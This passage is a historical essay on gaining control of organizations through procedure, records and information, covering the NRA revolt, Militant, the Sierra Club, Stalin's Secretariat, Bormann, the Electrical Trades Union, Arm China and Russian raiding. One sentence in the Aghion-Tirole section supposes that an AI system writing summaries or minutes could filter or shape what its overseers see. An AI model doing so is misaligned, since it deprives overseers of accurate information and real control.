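The leaders of the National Rifle Association (NRA) wanted to spend about $30 million, ten times its 1975 budget, on an outdoor center in New Mexico. Their fundraising consultants advised them to get out of politics and soften the association's image. Copies of the consultants' report leaked to Neal Knox, a magazine editor, and about fifteen others who wanted the NRA to fight gun control. The Firearms Coalition's *The Cincinnati Revolt* (2017), an account from the lobbying group that Knox later founded, describes what they did:

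1. They planned by telephone and mail for months, and met in San Antonio a month before the NRA's annual meeting.
2. Two lawyers among their allies, David and Susan Caplan, studied the New York law under which the NRA held its charter and found that members at the annual meeting had considerable power.
3. The group drafted a set of changes to the bylaws and chose Knox to introduce them.
4. At the meeting in May 1977, members passed the changes one by one over about eight hours.

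The insurgents made 15 demands, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *How gun rights radicals took over the NRA*. Members gained the right to nominate directors by petition, recall officers and elect the executive vice president, who ran the association. The board had previously filled that post. Members then dismissed senior officials and elected Harlon Carter, the former head of the NRA's lobbying arm, as executive vice president, finishing at about 3:30 in the morning. In *Crossfire*, Smyth quotes the journalist Osha Gray Davidson, who wrote that the insurgents used parliamentary procedure "as their heavy artillery".

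About 1,100 voting members attended the NRA's 1977 meeting in Cincinnati, according to *Cincinnati '77* (2019) in the NRA's magazine, American Rifleman. The NRA had 900,000 members when Carter took office, according to Moldea's *The NRA Goes to War With Itself* (1987). So a majority of about 551 people, or 0.06 percent of the members, was enough to change the rules for everyone.

The insurgents succeeded partly because the leaders had left members the power to propose bylaws, and partly because many people in the hall disliked the status quo that the leaders' plans had created. Membership more than tripled under Carter, which suggests that the new course was popular with gun owners. It doesn't show that the members of 1977 wanted it, because people who liked the new NRA were the most likely to join.

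Carter later used procedure against Knox, who had helped him win. Carter had a five-year term as executive vice president but resigned without warning at a board meeting in January 1985. The board suspended its rules and immediately elected Ray Arnett, a former Reagan administration official, by 54 votes to 15. Arnett went into the annual meeting as the incumbent, after about three months of favorable coverage in the NRA's magazines, and the members elected him over Knox by 2,014 to 881.

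According to Gun Culture 2.0's *Documenting the 2019 NRA Revolt at Indy Against Current NRA Leadership* (2019), members at the 2019 NRA meeting defeated a simpler maneuver by a show of hands. A board member in the seat nearest a microphone had moved to adjourn before members could consider their own resolutions.

### Militant in the Labour Party

The Militant tendency worked much more slowly. British followers of Trotsky practiced entryism, joining the Labour Party to recruit members and spread their ideas while keeping their own organization. They founded the newspaper *Militant* in 1964. Formally the group had no members, only supporters of the paper, who carried a card with Trotsky's picture on it. According to *Militant and the Trotskyist MPs in 1980s Britain*, having no formal members helped the group escape Labour's disciplinary measures until the party investigated it in 1981–82.

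Militant's main foothold was Labour's youth section. From 1972 a Militant supporter always led the section, and the post gave the group a seat on Labour's National Executive Committee. Militant supporters won three seats in Parliament between 1983 and 1987, and the youth section spent some of its money busing canvassers to the places where those candidates were standing. The group had more than 8,000 members by 1986 and a paid worker for every 32 members by 1987.

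The best-known description of Militant's methods in local parties is in the journalist Michael Crick's book *The March of Militant*. Richard Angell, the director of Progress, a group on Labour's right, summarized it in *Keep ‘cybernat’ politics at bay* (Progressive Britain, 2015). Militant supporters first filled meetings with procedural requests and arguments over the minutes, so that people with families and other commitments stopped coming. They then drove away more of their opponents by asking councillors and members of Parliament hostile questions. The few people left passed Militant's motions with hardly a speech against them. The minutes often recorded the vote as unanimous, and speakers at larger Labour meetings cited it as the local party's view.

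Angell was using the story against supporters of Jeremy Corbyn, who had just won the Labour leadership. One reader, a former member of the youth section, replied that it was "rubbish" to say boredom kept people away. He wrote that his own branch had over 100 members in the 1980s and lost three-quarters of them under Tony Blair. Neither Angell nor his critics offered attendance records.

Militant's opponents had helped to keep some local parties small. Crick reports that the politicians who had long run Labour in Liverpool often told newcomers that the party was "full up", although its membership was among the lowest in the country. This left few members to resist Militant when it arrived.

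Labour's leadership used the party's own rules against Militant, declaring it ineligible for affiliation in 1982, according to LSE's *Labour inquiry into Militant*. *The Militant Tendency and entrism in the Labour Party* recounts that the party expelled the newspaper's editorial board in 1983 and held an inquiry into the Liverpool party in 1985–86. A report from the time, reprinted in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026), expected more expulsions after Labour leader Neil Kinnock attacked Militant at the Bournemouth conference. It said the attack was also "a useful stick" for beating the rest of the Labour left.

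Two of the three Militant members of Parliament, Dave Nellist and Terry Fields, lost their places as Labour candidates and stood as independents in 1992. Nellist won 28.9 percent of the vote against 32.6 percent for the official Labour candidate, and Fields won 14.2 percent against Labour's 43.2. Their earlier victories had therefore depended partly on the Labour name. Neither Nellist's 1983 campaign posters nor those of Pat Wall, the third member, had mentioned Militant.

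### The Sierra Club, 2004

The Sierra Club, an American environmental organization with about 757,000 members, elects five of its 15 directors each year. Only 68,500 members, or 8.7 percent, voted in the 2003 election. A network called Sierrans for US Population Stabilization, which wanted the club to support lower immigration, needed only a few more seats for a majority. The network's website urged supporters to pay the $25 membership fee and vote, according to The Nation's *Sierra Club Votes for its Future*.

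Seventeen candidates stood for the five seats. A club committee had nominated eight of them, and the other nine had each collected at least 360 members' signatures, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bruising Board Fight*. The best-known insurgent was Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado, who admitted that his short membership was "a valid issue". Longtime members formed an opposing group, Groundswell Sierra, and in January the club sent members an emergency notice about outside organizations, including white nationalist groups, that might be trying to influence the vote.

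This time 171,616 members voted, a record 22.7 percent, according to the trade publication SGB. Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates* reports that the committee's candidates took all five seats with more than 100,000 votes each, while the leading insurgent had just under 16,000. A year later, members voted 102,455 to 19,898 against a proposal to support lower immigration.

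The slate would probably have lost even without the high turnout, though by a smaller margin. Suppose only 68,500 people had voted, as in the previous year, including all 16,000 supporters of the leading insurgent, and each could choose five candidates. The other 52,500 voters would have had 262,500 votes to divide among the 12 candidates outside the slate. That is an average of nearly 22,000 each, enough to beat him.

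The publicity may have mattered more because it informed members than because it raised turnout. In a quiet election, members who knew nothing about the dispute might have voted for a former governor because they recognized his name.

Turnout in the Sierra Club's board election had fallen to 7.39 percent by 2025, according to its *Board of Directors Election 2025* (2025). The fifth seat that year went to a candidate with 20,648 votes, from 3.7 percent of the members who received a ballot.

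### Rules open to all

The insurgents' common defence was that they had used rights every member had. The Firearms Coalition stresses that the Cincinnati group put its changes to the members and let them decide. Bill Elder, who spoke for the Sierra Club network, said there had been no noticeable rise in new members and that opposing outside groups, such as MoveOn.org, had far more effect. According to The Washington Times (2004), supporters of the slate also complained that the club's staff had tried to intimidate voters by campaigning against it.

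Militant's successors call the expulsions a witch-hunt. The Communist's *History and Lessons of the Militant Tendency* attributes the group's growth to its ideas and its roots in working-class organizations. Another reader of Angell's article pointed out that Labour had expelled Militant for having its own publication, caucuses and slates of candidates, and thought Progress worked in much the same way.

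This defence has considerable merit. Sitting leaders use agendas and mailing lists every day, and nobody calls it a takeover. Members who chose to skip a meeting have a weak complaint about the result. These insurgents also differed from Stalin's Secretariat, because any NRA member could have proposed a bylaw in Cincinnati, while Bolsheviks who organized around a rival program risked expulsion.

But the argument assumes that members know what they will be deciding and who is asking them. By the Firearms Coalition's own account, everyone arriving in Cincinnati sensed that something was about to happen, but nobody knew what. Members who stayed home had even less reason to think their bylaws were at stake. The argument is weaker still for Militant, which falsely claimed to be only a newspaper. The Sierra Club insurgents were the most open of the three. Their names were on a ballot sent to every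 member, and they lost by more than six to one.

People who win control of an organization through its rules can also change those rules to make it harder for others to do the same. In 2017 the NRA's president, Allan Cors, invoked the Cincinnati reforms when he asked members to approve new bylaw amendments. The members approved them, and it became significantly harder for board candidates to get on the ballot.

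## Control of records and information

Whoever controls information can influence people who are free to choose anything but depend on someone else to tell them what their options are. This differs from agenda control, in which a chair limits the choices put to a meeting.

### Who decides when the superior is busy

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior chooses one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would do her serious harm. She has probability *E* of learning what each project would bring, and her subordinate has probability *e*. If he learns this, he recommends the project that suits him best.

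If the superior has researched the projects herself, she picks her favorite and can ignore the subordinate. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly risks picking the harmful project and doing nothing gains nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

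Suppose the subordinate knows his field well, so that *e* is 0.9. The superior then takes on so much other work that *E* falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Outcome | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior chooses | 60% | 20% |
| The subordinate in effect chooses | 36% | 72% |
| Nothing happens | 4% | 8% |

The subordinate now decides twice as often, although nobody has changed the rules or his rights. The table keeps *e* fixed at 0.9, but in the model he also studies the projects harder when she is less likely to overrule him, so the full increase would be slightly larger.

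The superior loses less from this the more closely her subordinate's interests match hers. If her favorite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 50 to her on average, her expected gain falls from 78 to 56, leaving aside the effort she puts into her own research. If his favorite is also worth 100 to her, her expected gain falls only from 96 to 92. A superior who shares her subordinate's aims loses little by not checking his work, and may not notice how much he decides until their aims diverge. Kamenev and Zinoviev were roughly in this position while they and Stalin were fighting Trotsky.

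A subordinate may also prefer to keep his superior uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he gains from telling her something in advance that would help her research only if her favorite project would give him more than a fraction *e* of what his own would, where *e* is the probability that he learns the projects' payoffs himself. If *e* is 0.9, her project must give him more than 90 percent as much as his own, so a subordinate who is likely to be well informed shares what he knows only with a superior who wants almost exactly what he wants.

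A deadline has much the same effect as overload. The less time there is before a project loses its value, the less the superior investigates and the more readily she approves what is in front of her. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors, who usually have to approve the annual report if they get involved only once it reaches them.

None of this is necessarily bad management. Subordinates who expect to get their way show more initiative, and in the model the most profitable firm always gives its head more people than she can properly supervise. The model understates what an official can do, because its subordinate can withhold information but can't forge a document or stop other people from writing to his superior. Someone who runs the files and the mail can do both, and an AI system that writes a manager's summaries or a committee's minutes would have some of the same opportunities.

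### Who saw the Bolshevik party's papers

The Politburo was short of time even under Lenin, who complained about it. According to the Ukrainian historian Vorozhko (2021), in *Конспіратори при владі* ("Conspirators in Power"), when the Central Committee created Stalin's post of General Secretary in April 1922, it also decided that any decision of the Secretariat would count as the Central Committee's own unless a member of the Politburo or the Orgburo protested. Members could protest only if they had found time to read the decision and knew enough about the subject to object. The Orgburo seldom protested and, according to Podsheldolkin, approved the Secretariat's recommendations "almost mechanically".

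Meanwhile, the party was reducing the number of people who could read its papers. Vorozhko lists a series of decisions, most of them by the Politburo or the Orgburo.

| Date | Decision | Who knew less as a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Local parties no longer receive the minutes of the Central Committee, only extracts on particular questions | Provincial committees |
| February 1922 | The Politburo records its most secret decisions in separate minutes, which do not go to the Central Committee | The Central Committee, which elected the Politburo |
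| September 1922 | People who attend Central Committee meetings may not tell anyone what happened there | The rest of the party |
| April 1923 | Ministries bringing very secret questions to the Politburo may not give their reasons in writing, and arrange the matter with the Secretariat beforehand | Politburo members, who had no written case to study |
| December 1923 | The Politburo confirms that its minutes contain only decisions | Anyone who later wanted to know who had argued for what |

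The last decision came on 8 December, three days after the leadership had promised the party more democracy.

Stalin did not invent this secrecy. He had asked for tighter control of the minutes as early as November 1919, but so had others, and Lenin was stricter than most. In January 1922 Lenin proposed that one of the party's secretaries collect the most secret papers after use and burn them personally. The Bolsheviks had spent years as an illegal party, and they faced real thefts. July 1922 alone saw four cases of lost or stolen papers and codes, including Politburo minutes that disappeared from a courier's custody. In August Trotsky himself complained to the Politburo about leaks, and it told the Secretariat to remind every Central Committee member to keep the committee's business secret.

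The restrictions gave power to the office that held the papers. In September 1921 the party had set up the Bureau of the Secretariat, which later became the Secret Department. It handled the secret paperwork of the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, as well as all secret correspondence with the government and the provinces. Stalin took it over with his new post, and within three weeks one of his assistants, Amayak Nazaretyan, had written new rules for it. The head of the Bureau now checked whether officials were carrying out the decisions of all three bodies and reported to every meeting of the Secretariat. He also kept the keys to the fireproof safe. By November 1922 the Bureau had 35 posts, 18 of them in secret paperwork and six in the cipher bureau.

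The cipher bureau made the codes, trained the local clerks who used them and encoded messages to party organizations. In December 1923 Stalin ordered that only a fixed circle of people handle coded telegrams. A provincial secretary could therefore receive instructions that most of his elected committee never saw.

Podsheldolkin found that each provincial committee also had to send the Secretariat secret, informative and statistical reports. The Organization Department demanded accounts from 16 local secretaries in 1922 and from 39 in just the first months of 1923. A December 1923 list of secret subjects included conflicts inside party organizations, "friction" with trade unions and soviets, and offenses by senior officials. Only the centre could compare such conflicts across provinces.

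These reports may have been more useful for managing people than the assignment department's poor personnel records. They could show which secretary was in trouble with his committee and needed Moscow's support. There is less evidence that the Secretariat kept damaging files on its rivals in these years.

### "The Central Committee decided"

Control of paperwork also let the Secretariat issue orders in the name of the Central Committee. In December 1922, on Kaganovich's initiative, it began to issue circular letters of the Central Committee, and a month later it added another series of instructions. Local parties had to carry out both quickly and exactly. Molotov or Kuibyshev usually drafted them and the Secretariat approved them. According to Podsheldolkin, they opened with the words "The Central Committee decided", although the Secretariat had usually not consulted the committee's members.

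Vorozhko describes a slightly different procedure. Under rules of 7 December 1922, a special commission discussed each circular first, to save the Orgburo time, and the Orgburo gave final approval. Either way, the 27 Central Committee members whom the Congress had elected had no part in it. A local secretary who received a circular could not easily find this out, because he no longer got the committee's minutes. Disobeying a circular also meant disobeying the Central Committee, which could dissolve his organization.

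Zelenov and Pivovarov (2025) collected party leaders' uses of the phrase "apparatus of the Central Committee", which came to mean only the executive staff between 1922 and 1924. In 1921 Nikolai Krestinsky, then one of the committee's secretaries, used a similar phrase for the full committee together with its bureaus and their staff, and in 1923 Stalin still applied the word "apparatus" to the committee's 27 members.

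### How far the archives confirm Rosenfeldt

The Danish historian Niels Erik Rosenfeldt made the strongest case that Stalin ruled through this office. In *Knowledge and Power* (1978) he had to rely heavily on émigré accounts. According to Rees, the book treated Stalin's private office and the Secretariat's departments as the main places where the regime made policy, checked that officials carried it out and controlled staff. Rosenfeldt gave a key role to Alexander Poskrebyshev, Stalin's private secretary.

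Rosenfeldt returned to the subject after the archives opened. *Niels Erik Rosenfeldt, The “Special” World* (Zakharova, 2009), a review of the resulting two-volume work, describes a "Secret Secretariat" made up of the Secret Department, the later Special Sector and Stalin's personal staff. It sent out papers by courier and in code, and officials had to return extracts from Politburo minutes within about a week. Its staff grew from 12 in the early 1920s to about a hundred by the end of the decade. Vorozhko's figure of 35 posts for November 1922 fits that growth if the 12 refers to an earlier date or a narrower unit.

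The archives therefore support Rosenfeldt on the existence of the office, its rules and its reach. They also show much more secrecy than outsiders had guessed. According to *Secret Leviathan*, historians had 3,990 published decrees of the Soviet government and its main economic committee from 1930 to 1941, and took them for a large part of the total. The secret business turned out to be about ten times larger than the published business. But these decrees date from after Stalin had won. The evidence from the years when he was still competing for power consists mostly of instructions about who was supposed to know what. The thefts and leaks suggest that people often broke these instructions.

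The archives are much less clear about how far Stalin's staff influenced him. Rosenfeldt portrays Poskrebyshev as a gatekeeper who read hundreds of documents a day, summarized them for Stalin and mattered more than Stalin's closest allies in the Politburo. Zakharova notes that some of Rosenfeldt's hypotheses cannot be checked, because he had no access to the sources and officials burned some of the originals. The diary of Stalin's Kremlin office, which Rees describes, also counts against the idea of a single gatekeeper. It lists more than 7,000 visitors between 1924 and 1953, including lower-ranking officials whom Stalin could question without going through their superiors.

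Stalin seems to have understood the danger of depending on what others put in front of him. In 1931 he complained to Kaganovich that one minister's habit of reopening settled questions was turning the Politburo into "an organ for rubber stamping" the ministries' resolutions. Zakharova reports that his colleagues gave way to him in the 1930s out of fear, but also because he was better informed than they were.

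The rest of the party's central staff had less control over information. In *Ideology without Organization?*, Kassof studied the Central Committee's Press Department, which tried to bring order to Soviet book publishing. In 1924 it worked through an association of about 70 publishing houses, which asked its members for their plans in advance, but only one complied. In July 1925 the department had to send a second warning to more than 25 publishers, including some of the largest. Kassof also finds that secrecy caused trouble inside the apparatus, whose staff could have quite different ideas from Molotov's about what their own department was for.

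Molotov had more success, because he controlled the text. In May 1925 the Press Department asked the Orgburo for the power to make each publishing house specialize. Most speakers opposed the plan, as did Molotov, but he pressed for a vote to pass the resolution once an editor had revised it to reflect the discussion. The version published in the newspaper Izvestia on 9 June left out the department's power to enforce specialization but kept its right to review the political content of publishers' plans, which the leadership could use against Trotsky's supporters.

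Control of information probably did less than control of appointments to defeat Stalin's main rivals. Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev sat on the Politburo and received papers that other party members did not. The restrictions had more effect on the people whose support those rivals needed. Podsheldolkin was struck by how calm Pravda and Izvestia looked in the autumn of 1923, when the Politburo was already bitterly divided. Delegates who heard about a dispute late, and from officials who had taken a side, could not easily judge it.

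### Martin Bormann

Hitler saw fewer people as the war went on, which gave his secretary, Martin Bormann, a chance to gain influence that Stalin's habits made harder to find. Bormann had run the office of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party. When Hess flew to Scotland in May 1941, Hitler renamed the office the Party Chancellery and put Bormann in charge. In April 1943 Hitler also gave him the title of Secretary to the Führer.

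Bormann took notes when Hitler talked, often over meals, and sent out some of his remarks as instructions. A minister who received one could hardly ask Hitler whether he had meant it, since Bormann usually arranged appointments with him. Hans Lammers, who headed the Reich Chancellery and had handled the government's business with Hitler, found it almost impossible to see him in the last part of the war. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Bormann kept *E* low by limiting what reached his superior, and supplied the proposals himself.

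Bormann never fully controlled access to Hitler. Heinrich Himmler, Joseph Goebbels and the armaments minister Albert Speer had their own access for much of the war, as did many of the regional party leaders Bormann was supposed to supervise.

The last days of the Nazi regime show both the strength and the limits of Martin Bormann's position. On 23 April 1945 Hermann Göring, Hitler's designated successor, telegraphed from Bavaria to ask whether he should take over, as a decree of 1941 provided. Bormann presented the message to Hitler as an attempt to seize power, and Hitler dismissed Göring from his offices. After Hitler killed himself on 30 April, Bormann telegraphed Admiral Karl Dönitz to tell him that he, Dönitz, was the new successor, but did not mention Hitler's death, which Dönitz learned of only the next day.

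Hitler's testament had named Bormann minister for the party, but the post was worthless without Hitler. Bormann died while trying to escape from Berlin on 2 May. Germany was about to surrender, so it is unclear how much power he might have kept if the regime had outlasted Hitler. But other officials had obeyed him because they believed he was passing on Hitler's wishes, and he had placed few people who had their own reasons to keep him in office. Stalin also lost his patron when Lenin turned against him, but by then his post depended on a Central Committee that had its own reasons to keep him.

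### The count in the Electrical Trades Union

Bormann's notes worked only as long as their readers believed they came from Hitler. Other records have legal force, so the holder of a ballot return, a company seal or an entry in a public register can act on it even when everyone involved knows something is wrong, until somebody with the authority to correct the record does so.

In the 1950s Communists led Britain's Electrical Trades Union, which had more than 200,000 members. When its general secretary, Frank Haxell, stood for re-election in 1959, each branch counted its own votes and posted the result to head office, which could disallow returns that broke the rules. Head office disallowed the votes of many branches and announced that Haxell had beaten John Byrne, an anti-Communist, by about a thousand votes.

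Byrne and another member, Frank Chapple, sued. In June 1961 Mr Justice Winn ruled in the High Court that Foulkes, Haxell and other officials had conspired to rig the election by fraud. One of their methods was to replace the original envelopes of branch returns with others that carried later postmarks from the branches' home towns, so that head office could disallow the votes under the rule against late returns. The judge declared Byrne the elected general secretary.

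Control of the count had let the leaders choose the winner without changing any member's vote. Members could appeal within the union, but their appeals went to bodies the same leaders dominated. The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, had pressed for an inquiry but had no power to recount the votes. Only a court could do that, and it did so more than a year after the result, only because two members took on the expense of a long trial.

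The judgment replaced only one official, and the old leadership still held a majority on the union's executive. The executive refused the federation's demands about the officials involved, so the federation expelled the union in September 1961. Byrne's side won control of the executive in elections later that year.

### Arm China's seal

In China, a company's seal, or chop, largely serves as its signature, and a contract that carries it will normally bind the company. The company also has one registered legal representative, who can act on its behalf and is listed in the government's business register.

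Arm, the British chip designer, sold 51 percent of its Chinese business to a group of Chinese investors in 2018. In June 2020 the board of the joint venture, Arm China, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu disputed the vote and refused to leave. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its seal, and the board could not easily register a successor without the company's documents.

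Wu went on running the company. He could sign for it, deal with its staff and customers, and announce through its official accounts that he was still in charge. He also controlled roughly a sixth of the shares through investment firms. The shareholders who wanted him out held a large majority, but for almost two years they couldn't make him leave.

The deadlock ended in late April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities who kept the register accepted new filings that replaced Wu as legal representative. The board installed two co-chief executives. Wu protested, but he could no longer point to the register to support his claim. Arm's Japanese owner, SoftBank, was preparing to list Arm on the stock market and was eager to end the dispute.

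### Raiding companies through the register

The Arm China dispute began with a genuine chief executive who kept his papers. In Russia in the 2000s, outsiders took companies by manufacturing the papers. Russians call this *reiderstvo*, from the English word "raider", but it had little to do with buying shares. A typical raid went as follows:

1. The raiders got copies of a company's documents, signatures and seal, sometimes from an employee or a corrupt official.
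2. They forged the minutes of a shareholders' meeting or a sale of shares, and filed them with the state register, which entered a new owner or director.
3. They got a court order that recognized the change, often from a court far away, in a case that the real owners knew nothing about.
4. They took over the premises with guards or bailiffs, and quickly sold the assets through several companies to a buyer who claimed to know nothing of the fraud.

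The register entry was crucial because banks, bailiffs, buyers and everyone else relied on it, and when they looked up the company they found the raiders' name. The officials who made the entry mostly checked whether the forms were complete, not whether the meeting had taken place.

The best-known case involved three Russian companies belonging to Hermitage, an investment fund. By Hermitage's account, police took the companies' seals and founding documents in a search in June 2007, and ownership of the companies was then transferred to a firm owned by Viktor Markelov, who had a criminal record. Lawyers whom Hermitage had never hired appeared in court for the companies and admitted to about a billion dollars of invented debts. These debts wiped out the companies' past profits on paper, and in December the new owners used the losses to claim back $230 million in taxes that the companies had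 paid. The tax offices approved the refund within about a day.

Hermitage had already moved its assets out of the companies, so the money came from the Russian treasury. A court later convicted Markelov of fraud. Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser to Hermitage who had testified about the role of police officers, was arrested in 2008 and died in custody a year later. The Russian authorities have always rejected Hermitage's account, and in 2013 a Moscow court posthumously convicted Magnitsky of tax evasion.

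The owners of a raided company could ask a court to cancel the false entry, but they had to go through the same system of courts, police and registrars that had accepted the forgeries, and the assets might have changed hands several times by the time they won. In 2010 Russia made it a specific crime to file false information in the company register or to falsify the minutes of a shareholders' meeting.

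## When administrative control wins and when it fails

Stalin's victory alone can't show how much the Secretariat contributed to it, because he also had allies and a good reputation among officials, and his opponents made mistakes. The men who ran the Secretariat after him won some contests and lost others, so the later successions are a better test.

### Khrushchev and Malenkov, 1953–1955

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Georgy Malenkov probably knew the party's appointments system better than any of his rivals. Papers Past's *Career of New Leader*, a newspaper profile from that month, reported that he ran the Secretariat and, like Stalin, had built his career on the party's daily administration. An informant in the CIA's *Malenkov, G N/Khrushchev, N S* (1953) claimed that he had handled all regional and city party appointments.

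After becoming head of the government, Malenkov remained a party secretary for only nine days. On 14 March the Central Committee released him from the job through which, according to TIME's *Communists*, "Stalin fashioned his real control over Russia". That left Nikita Khrushchev as the senior secretary. In September the committee elected him First Secretary, though TIME still ranked him second to Malenkov.

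Malenkov's choice was less foolish than it looks now, because nobody could be sure at the time that the party would prevail. Lenin had led the country as head of the government, and Titov's *The role of the department for party organs in centre-periphery relations* describes three centers of power at the end of Stalin's rule: the government, the security police and the party.

At first Khrushchev controlled only part of the appointments system. Using the Secretariat's minutes, Gorlizki found in *Party Revivalism and the Death of Stalin* (1995) that Khrushchev supervised the department for party bodies, while Nikolai Shatalin, an ally of Malenkov, took over the department that selected and placed personnel. Khrushchev's share was still large. By January 1954 the department for party bodies had 2,235 posts on its main list and 4,539 on a secondary one, according to Titov. In 1955 its staff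 made 545 inspection trips to the regions, some lasting 40 days.

Malenkov resigned as prime minister on 8 February 1955, and Shatalin lost his post a month later. The standard account, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Succession to Stalin* follows, is that Khrushchev won by reviving the party apparatus and reasserting its control over the state, helped by his farming program and his alliances with Anastas Mikoyan, Nikolai Bulganin and Marshal Georgy Zhukov. These allies did not owe their standing or careers to the Secretariat. Army officers had also arrested the most dangerous contender, the police chief Lavrenty Beria, in the Kremlin in June 1953. Control of appointments therefore explains only part of Khrushchev's rise.

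### The vote of June 1957

In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the party Presidium (the Politburo's name since 1952), including Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich, tried to remove Khrushchev as First Secretary. Khrushchev replied that the Central Committee had elected him and only it could dismiss him. Zhukov, the defence minister, refused to acknowledge the Presidium's decision and used military planes to bring Central Committee members to Moscow (Torigian 2022, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*).

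At the meeting Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of having approved the execution of 38,679 people during Stalin's terror. He read out the insults they had written on a condemned commander's last letter, and members of the audience shouted "Butchers!" The Central Committee kept Khrushchev and expelled Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich. Dmitri Shepilov, one of Khrushchev's fellow secretaries, had sided with them and also lost his post.

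The circular flow of power seems to explain the result. Many of the committee's members were regional party secretaries whose posts were on lists that Khrushchev's staff controlled. By 1956 the list for Russia alone included 67 provincial first secretaries and 578 heads of local party departments.

Torigian thinks explanations of this kind assume the party had clearer rules than it did. He compares two models of a leadership contest and treats the circular flow of power as a version of the first.

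| Question | Economic model | Authority model |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people support a contender? | He offers jobs or popular policies | He has prestige and old ties to them, or damaging information about his rivals |
| Who decides? | A fixed selectorate | Whichever body a contender can get to decide |
| What do the army and police do? | Carry out the decision | Choose which decisions to obey |

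The events of 1957 fit the second model on all three points, but Khrushchev's appointments still mattered. He wanted the Central Committee to decide because he expected to win there, and Zhukov's planes would have helped him little if they had brought in Molotov's supporters. But without Zhukov, Khrushchev's supporters might have arrived too late. An economic reform that spring gave the regional secretaries a third motive, because it increased their influence by moving the management of industry from ministries in Moscow to regional councils. We can't tell from the vote whether they were repaying Khrushchev for their posts or for the reform.

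Zhukov's own power did not last. Khrushchev dismissed him in October 1957, four months after the vote.

### Khrushchev's fall, 1964

Khrushchev had a stronger hold on appointments in 1964 than in 1957. Vitaly Titov, an official from Kharkov in Ukraine, had headed the department for party bodies since 1961 and had been a Central Committee secretary since November 1962. A historian also named Titov calls these the two most powerful posts in the Central Committee's apparatus. Yet on 14 October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev and replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev, another of its secretaries.

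Khrushchev had made the regional secretaries insecure. In 1961 the party adopted a rule that regular elections must replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and a third of each regional committee. In November 1962 he split the party's local organizations into industrial and agricultural branches, so that many secretaries had to share a province with a rival. This also made the secretaries answerable for the economy while harvests and food supplies were getting worse. The Central Committee reversed the split at its first meeting after his fall.

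In 1923 provincial secretaries supported Stalin because the opposition's demand for elections threatened their jobs. By 1964 the threat to their successors came from Khrushchev, who had appointed them. If officials follow a patron mainly to stay in office, they have a reason to abandon him once he becomes the main danger to their careers.

The plotters also learned from 1957. They won over the Presidium first and then summoned a Central Committee that was ready to agree. Vladimir Semichastny, head of the KGB, the security police, was on their side. He had run the appointments department until Khrushchev sent him to a lesser post in Azerbaijan.

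Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, disputes the idea that unpopular policies made Khrushchev's fall inevitable. He argues that Khrushchev was still very powerful, and that his deputies acted because they feared he was about to replace them. On this account, Khrushchev's power over appointments provoked the plot against him.

### From Brezhnev to Gorbachev

Archontology lists the dates on which each secretary took and left office, so it is possible to compare the winners and their main rivals.

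| Contest | Winner and his position | Main rival and his position |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–55 | Khrushchev, senior secretary, then First Secretary | Malenkov, who had left the Secretariat in March 1953 |
| 1957 | Khrushchev, First Secretary | Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich, none of them a secretary |
| 1964 | Brezhnev, secretary again since June 1963 | Khrushchev, First Secretary |
| 1982 | Yuri Andropov, secretary again since May 1982 | Konstantin Chernenko, secretary since 1976 |
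| 1984 | Chernenko, secretary since 1976 | Mikhail Gorbachev, secretary since 1978 |
| 1985 | Gorbachev, secretary since 1978 | Grigory Romanov, secretary since 1983 |

Every winner was a secretary at the time, so a seat in the Secretariat was nearly a requirement for leading the party, but it didn't determine which secretary would win. Andropov was a secretary from 1962 to 1967 and then ran the KGB for 15 years. He returned to the Secretariat less than six months before Brezhnev died, yet he beat Chernenko, who had been there for six years and had long managed the Central Committee's paperwork.

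Running appointments was not enough to take control of the Soviet Communist Party. Ivan Kapitonov headed the department that chose and supervised regional secretaries from 1964 to 1983 but never joined the Politburo. Unlike Stalin, he filled posts on behalf of leaders who were active and could dismiss him.

Party office lost its value when politicians could win power outside the party. Boris Yeltsin was a Central Committee secretary for less than eight months in 1985–86 and lost his leading party posts after quarrelling with the leadership. He returned through competitive elections, and Russian voters elected him president in June 1991. After hard-liners failed to seize power that August, he suspended the party's activities in Russia. Gorbachev resigned as general secretary on 24 August, and by then the party's lists of reserved posts could no longer protect him.

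### Hua Guofeng and Deng Xiaoping

In China, Hua Guofeng held all the main posts and still lost power to Deng Xiaoping. Hua was already premier when Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and he then became chairman of the party and of its Military Commission, which controlled the army. Deng was out of office because Mao had dismissed him that spring. He returned in July 1977 as one of Hua's several deputies.

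On 1 August 1977 a huge portrait of Deng appeared on stage at the army's anniversary celebration, and the whole crowd stood to applaud. The party center issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, but staff officers mocked it and the army's political department made little effort to circulate it. Torigian quotes a general's son, who wrote that "the voice of the center" had never seemed "so weak and powerless". Deng had helped to lead the generals in the civil war, and Hua had no comparable record.

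Hua gave up the premiership in 1980, and in June 1981 the Central Committee replaced him as chairman of both the party and its Military Commission. Deng took over the Military Commission but never became party chairman or premier. Much of Hua's authority had come from Mao, who died in 1976, just as much of Bormann's had come from Hitler.

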